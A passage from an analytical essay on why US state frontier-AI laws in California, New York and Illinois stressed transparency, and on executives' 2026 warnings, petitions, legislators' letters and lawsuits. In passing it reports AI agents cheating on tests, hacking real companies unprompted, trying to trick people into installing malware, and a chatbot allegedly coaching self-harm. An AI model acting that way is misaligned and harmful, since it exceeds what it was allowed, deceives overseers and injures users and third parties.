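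### The threat of preemption

The sponsors did not soften their bills in the summer of 2025, when the threat of federal preemption was greatest. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June, with its release ban intact, while the moratorium was before the US Senate. If preemption had caused the sponsors' choice, they should have softened their bills then.

Wiener expanded SB 53 eight days after the Senate removed the moratorium. The vote may have encouraged him, since there was little point in adding duties that Congress was about to make unenforceable. But the panel's final report explains the timing just as well, and he had described his plan in January, months before House Republicans proposed the moratorium.

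Preemption probably influenced Newsom more than it influenced Wiener. The Office of the Governor of California released the Working Group's findings in *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025). The release gave child sexual abuse images, deepfakes and robocall scams as examples of what those laws prevent, although the panel had concentrated on frontier models. After attacking Trump for blocking state AI laws, Newsom would have found it awkward to veto one that followed his own experts' advice.

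The sponsors cited Washington as a reason to act. Gounardes said Congress could not "legislate its way out of a paper bag", and Bores said a federal law would be best but "the optimal version is one that exists", as Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported. This explains why they wanted a state law, but not why anyone would argue for transparency instead of safety standards, since a moratorium would have blocked both.

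The case that preemption was a cause is strongest for Hochul. She sent back her rewrite the same week Trump signed his order, a overlap Axios noted while the order was still being prepared. Matching California also weakened the complaint that companies faced a patchwork of state laws. Bores had used this tactic before, when he copied a California law that stops employers from claiming inventions their staff make in their own time. The technology industry supported it because it created no extra work.

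Although the final version of Trump's order didn't mention SB 53, a leaked draft had named it as an example of a burdensome state law, according to Phillips-Robins and Singer. Copying SB 53 was therefore a poor way for Hochul to avoid the White House's attention. Her rewrite makes more sense as an attempt to satisfy the companies than to satisfy Trump.

### How the explanations rank

The best-supported explanation for Wiener's emphasis on transparency is the veto and the Working Group. He announced his plan before the Working Group reported, carried it out soon after the report, and cited the group almost every time he explained the bill.

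In California, the need for a bill that could pass is a close second to the influence of the governor's expert panel as an explanation, and it may be the underlying cause. The two are hard to separate because following the panel was an obvious way to win the governor's signature. In New York, which had no such panel, the need to pass a bill is the strongest explanation. Bores designed his bill around the objections to SB 1047, and Hochul then removed what the industry disliked most. The New York conclusion is less certain because Hochul has not explained her reasons.

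Preemption ranks third. It may have affected when politicians acted and how closely New York copied California, but there is little sign that it changed the sponsors' arguments.

The companies' change of tone in 2025 is the least supported explanation for the sponsors' choice. Most of it came too late, nobody involved is known to have cited it as a reason, and the New York sponsors were quoting Altman in July. The companies' opposition to SB 1047 in 2024 mattered far more, mainly because it helped defeat the bill and showed Wiener which provisions he could not get past Newsom.

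New documents could change this order, especially the communications with Wiener's office that the Senate Rules Committee would not release to San Francisco Public Press. For example, an email from an aide advising that the executives' warnings be dropped because the executives had changed their message would be better evidence than anything now public.

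## What happened when the warnings returned in 2026

In 2026 the heads of leading AI companies warned of danger more insistently than in 2025, and several again asked for binding rules. If quieter warnings had held back SB 53 and the RAISE Act, as the usual account holds, states should then have passed laws that required more than transparency, and sponsors should have gone back to quoting chief executives. Illinois did pass a somewhat stronger law, but its legislature voted before most of the new warnings appeared. The sponsors of the state laws mainly cited what AI systems had done, while a group of nonprofits suing the companies made the most use of what executives had said.

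### From transparency to testing

In a long essay in January, Amodei wrote that talk of doom had peaked in 2023 and 2024, and he criticized the later emphasis on opportunity for ignoring many real threats. He thought the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than it had been in 2023, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). His account gives some support to the idea of an industry-wide retreat, since he had kept warning throughout. But the rules he wanted were still about transparency, as Semafor reported, along with controls on chip exports to China.

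OpenAI was more worried about alarming talk. In April its policy chief, Lehane, said some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better*). A week earlier, a man who feared human extinction had allegedly thrown a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home. Lehane criticized both "doomers" and people who promised everyone a life of leisure. Much of the talk he was answering was about jobs, so his remarks were only partly a complaint about warnings of catastrophe.

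By June, Amodei wanted much more than transparency. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed that outside testers check the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government would be able to block a model that failed. He compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. The proposal was close to the licence Altman had requested in 2023 and to the prior approval he had called disastrous in 2025.

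Amodei also explained why Anthropic had supported transparency laws in 2025. He wrote that nobody yet knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have missed the worst of them. He added that most policymakers still saw AI as an ordinary technology, and that transparency had felt like "all that was possible". Amodei had supported SB 53 but had not written it, and people often make their reasons sound neater in hindsight. But he had warned about catastrophe throughout 2025, so if his account of that year is right, a chief executive's warnings were not enough to persuade legislators to go further.

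In July, so many company leaders published plans for AI that Axios titled an article *AI's manifesto war*. The table lists the year's main proposals.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they proposed |
|---|---|---|
| January | Amodei | Transparency rules and chip export controls |
| June | Amodei | Compulsory outside testing, with government power to block a release |
| 14 July | Hassabis | An industry-funded body under federal oversight to test models, at first voluntarily |
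| 28 July | Zuckerberg | Wide access to powerful AI, so that a few companies and governments do not control it |
| 28 July | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies | International tools for slowing AI development |
| September | Amodei | Outside evaluators inside each company, then agreed limits on the pace of progress |
| 30 November | Amodei | A law that includes testing, audits and speed limits |
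| 30 November | Altman and Brockman | Agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability |

Zuckerberg was more worried about who would control AI than about catastrophe. Four days before Zuckerberg published his plan, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, argued for models that anyone can download and persuaded Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter supporting them.

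The employees' petition, "Pacing the Frontier", came closest to the 2023 extinction statement in its range of signatures. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* listed chief executives and chief scientists among the first signatories. Unlike the extinction statement, the petition made a specific request, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories wanted these tools ready in case a slowdown became necessary, but were not asking for an immediate one.

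OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi). Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording and that pacing AI was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He wanted the government, not any one company, to decide when to slow down. Fourteen months earlier, he had told the Senate he was increasingly afraid of policy going too far.

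Meanwhile, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Critics could fairly call it hypocrisy, but another explanation, given in the petition, is that no company can risk slowing down alone. That would also make voluntary promises unreliable, which was why Wiener had wanted to write them into law.

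In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's systems without being asked to. He thought the facts had changed since 2023, when a slowdown had "made little sense" because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying their misbehaviour.

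Altman and Musk were also asking for more government oversight by then, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Washington responded much as it had in 2023. President Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy", and the Speaker of the House largely deferred to him. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Mark Warner, a Democratic senator and former technology executive.

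On 30 November Amodei outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He called for risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and rules on the general pace of development. He still thought stopping altogether was neither possible nor desirable. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei wrote that the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks was a real sacrifice and better evidence of sincere concern than another essay.

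Altman and Brockman published their own proposal the same day. They wanted companies to agree on limits to AI's abilities and to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's report *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Brockman had been a main backer of the super PAC that campaigned against Bores.

### Illinois and outside audits

Illinois is the best evidence of what a state could pass in 2026. On 6 July Governor J. B. Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, which made Illinois the third state with a law on frontier models and the first to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Wiener and Bores had both included outside audit requirements in their 2025 bills and then removed them. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start in 2028, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights'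 *Show Your Work* (2026).

Most of SB 315 resembles the California and New York laws. It has the same revenue threshold for large developers, and its 72-hour reporting deadline and maximum fines match New York's. Like California's law, it protects whistleblowers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a law firm's summary (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026), called SB 315's audits a significant step beyond what the other two states required.

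But the auditor only checks whether a company has followed its own safety plan, not whether the plan is good. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, said that a company could do everything in its plan, pass the audit, and still release something dangerous. Vague plans are an even bigger problem. The NYU centre quoted one company's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input", which the company can't violate whatever it does. SB 315 therefore makes companies' disclosures more trustworthy but doesn't set a minimum standard of safety. *Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three state laws as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

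The sponsors openly warned of catastrophe. Senator Mary Edly-Allen said the law would put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats. Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, emphasized harms that had already happened. He said at the signing that AI had inspired a mass shooting and that someone had used it to attack a town's water and drainage utility, as Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*.

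Didech also alluded to Anthropic's decision not to release its Mythos model to the public because it was too powerful as a cyberweapon. This warning from a developer was more persuasive than a remark to a journalist because Anthropic had given up sales to act on it. Didech's allusion was slightly out of date, since Anthropic had released a model of the same class with extra safeguards in June, according to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

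Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the bill, and Anthropic said it was the first AI laboratory to do so. OpenAI's position had changed more. In March 2025 it had asked the White House to override state laws on frontier models, but in April 2026 its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told an Illinois Senate committee that Illinois, California and New York could lead by adopting "aligned frameworks". She still thought the federal government was best placed to regulate frontier safety. But with Congress doing nothing, three similar state laws were probably the closest OpenAI could get to a national standard.

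Unlike the two companies, TechNet, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed the Illinois bill. TechNet said it would force private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them. The trade associations' concern about the shortage of qualified auditors and agreed methods was reasonable, but the delay until 2028 gives companies time to develop both. Only five senators, all Republicans, voted against the bill, and the House passed it unanimously.

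The timing makes it hard to credit the new warnings for the audit requirement in Illinois's SB 315. The legislature had passed the bill before Amodei published his June essay, which lists it among the laws Anthropic had helped to pass. Pritzker signed it eight days before Hassabis published his plan. Amodei's January essay and the decision to restrict Mythos came early enough to help. But OpenAI told the Illinois committee that it was open to state laws in the same month that Lehane complained about irresponsible talk, so a company can evidently become more supportive of a bill while saying less about danger.

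Bills in other states followed the same pattern. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks and included bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among its examples. Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that legislators around the country had dropped broad AI bills that governors had vetoed or blocked, and returned with narrower ones. Wiener had done the same after SB 1047, which suggests that governors were still shaping what states passed in 2026.

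### The sponsors write to the companies

On 3 September, Wiener, Bores, Gounardes, Didech and Edly-Allen sent the companies *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They asked all frontier laboratories to agree immediately on a framework, verifiable by independent outsiders, for pacing AI development, and to keep to it until progress on safety had clearly overtaken progress on capabilities.

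The legislators cited recent reports of AI agents cheating on tests, hacking real companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. They did not quote Altman, Amodei or any other executive, although the July statements would have supported their case. But they wrote of the need to "pace the frontier", the title of the employees' petition.

One possible reason is that they were writing to the companies, which didn't need to hear their own warnings again. In "Sam Altman is Right", Gounardes and Bores had been trying to persuade a governor, so quoting a famous executive was more useful. The letter could still have accused the companies of ignoring their own warnings, but it appealed to their "technical expertise" and "moral responsibility" instead. Incidents were also better evidence by then, because a break-in at another company is harder to dismiss than a chief executive's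 forecast, which can be taken for marketing.

The companies were still an important source of this evidence. Axios reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The California State Senate's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, the press release for the letter, also mentioned that OpenAI had just unveiled its first model to reach its own "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. As in 2025, the sponsors were turning from speeches to companies' reports about particular models, even though the speeches had become more useful.

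It was strange for these five people to ask for a private agreement, since Wiener had spent two years arguing that voluntary promises were not enough. The signatories wrote that an agreement would not replace laws, but that they wanted one because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They also insisted on outside verification, which the companies' earlier promises had often lacked. The companies probably could not agree on such a pact by themselves. Amodei wrote that month that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

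### The congressman and the lawsuit

Others did use the warnings. On 4 August Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, supported the employees' petition and called for mandatory rules. In *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), he referred to "serious warnings from the people building them" and then to the hacking incidents. He used the warnings as both evidence of danger and political cover, much as Gounardes and Bores had used Altman's remarks in July 2025.

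AI companies were again accused of inconsistency. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies wrote that there was a "limited window" to prepare for widespread cyberattacks using AI, and asked governments to pay for better defences. The consumer group Public Citizen objected in *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter* that the same companies were fighting to weaken or block safeguards. Its policy director, JB Branch, complained that they released powerful systems and fought regulation "tooth and nail" before asking for help, according to Common Dreams. This criticism was too sweeping for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had just supported the Illinois law, but it fitted the trade associations well.

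On 12 November Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the AI division of Musk's SpaceX in a San Francisco court to stop them from developing or deploying new frontier models. The complaint cites comments by Amodei and Musk about AI's potential to destroy civilisation, as well as the recent incidents, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits argue that the companies have broken California's law against unfair business practices and created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health or comfort.

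The plaintiffs seek far more than Wiener or Bores proposed in any bill, and more than Amodei has asked for, since he opposes a halt. A court may accept that he sincerely believes AI could be catastrophic and still decide that it has no legal power to stop an industry. The warnings are also less useful against Meta, since Amodei does not speak for the company and its own leaders have said much less about extinction.

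*Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) illustrates the leaders' warnings by quoting Musk, who said in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction", and Amodei, who said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of things going "really, really badly". If the complaint relies on remarks like these, the nonprofits didn't need new warnings from the leaders. The incidents were new, however, and allowed the nonprofits to argue that some of the harm had already begun.

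State officials also went to court, more over harm to users than over executives' predictions. Florida sued OpenAI in June, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Eight more states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached people to harm themselves or others.

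### Why the comparison is weak

The new warnings came too late to have much effect on state laws in 2026. New York and Illinois pass most of their bills by June, and California's session ended in August. Bills introduced in 2027 will be a better test of the warnings' influence, particularly if they include a ban on dangerous releases, as the RAISE Act once did, or the mandatory testing that Amodei wants.

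Even if many strict laws had passed, they would not have proved that the warnings were responsible, because any of several other changes could have made legislators bolder. Models had become much more capable, and some had attacked real organisations. Angelo cited a poll in which only 26 percent of American voters had a positive view of AI and 46 percent had a negative one. Democrats won control of Congress in November while stressing the need to regulate AI.

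The same events also partly caused the warnings. Amodei gave the OpenAI incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, and the sponsors cited similar incidents. Because the incident helped prompt Amodei's warning, the two are not independent evidence, and a legislator who already knew about the hacking would learn less from the warning than one who didn't.

The comparison is more useful for judging what sponsors chose to cite, because they could cite warnings at any time of year. By September they had more warnings to quote than in 2025, from more companies and with more specific requests for regulation. They still wrote a letter that quoted none of them. That is one letter, written for an unusual audience, but it gives little reason to think that sponsors had left the executives out of their arguments in 2025 only because the executives were silent.
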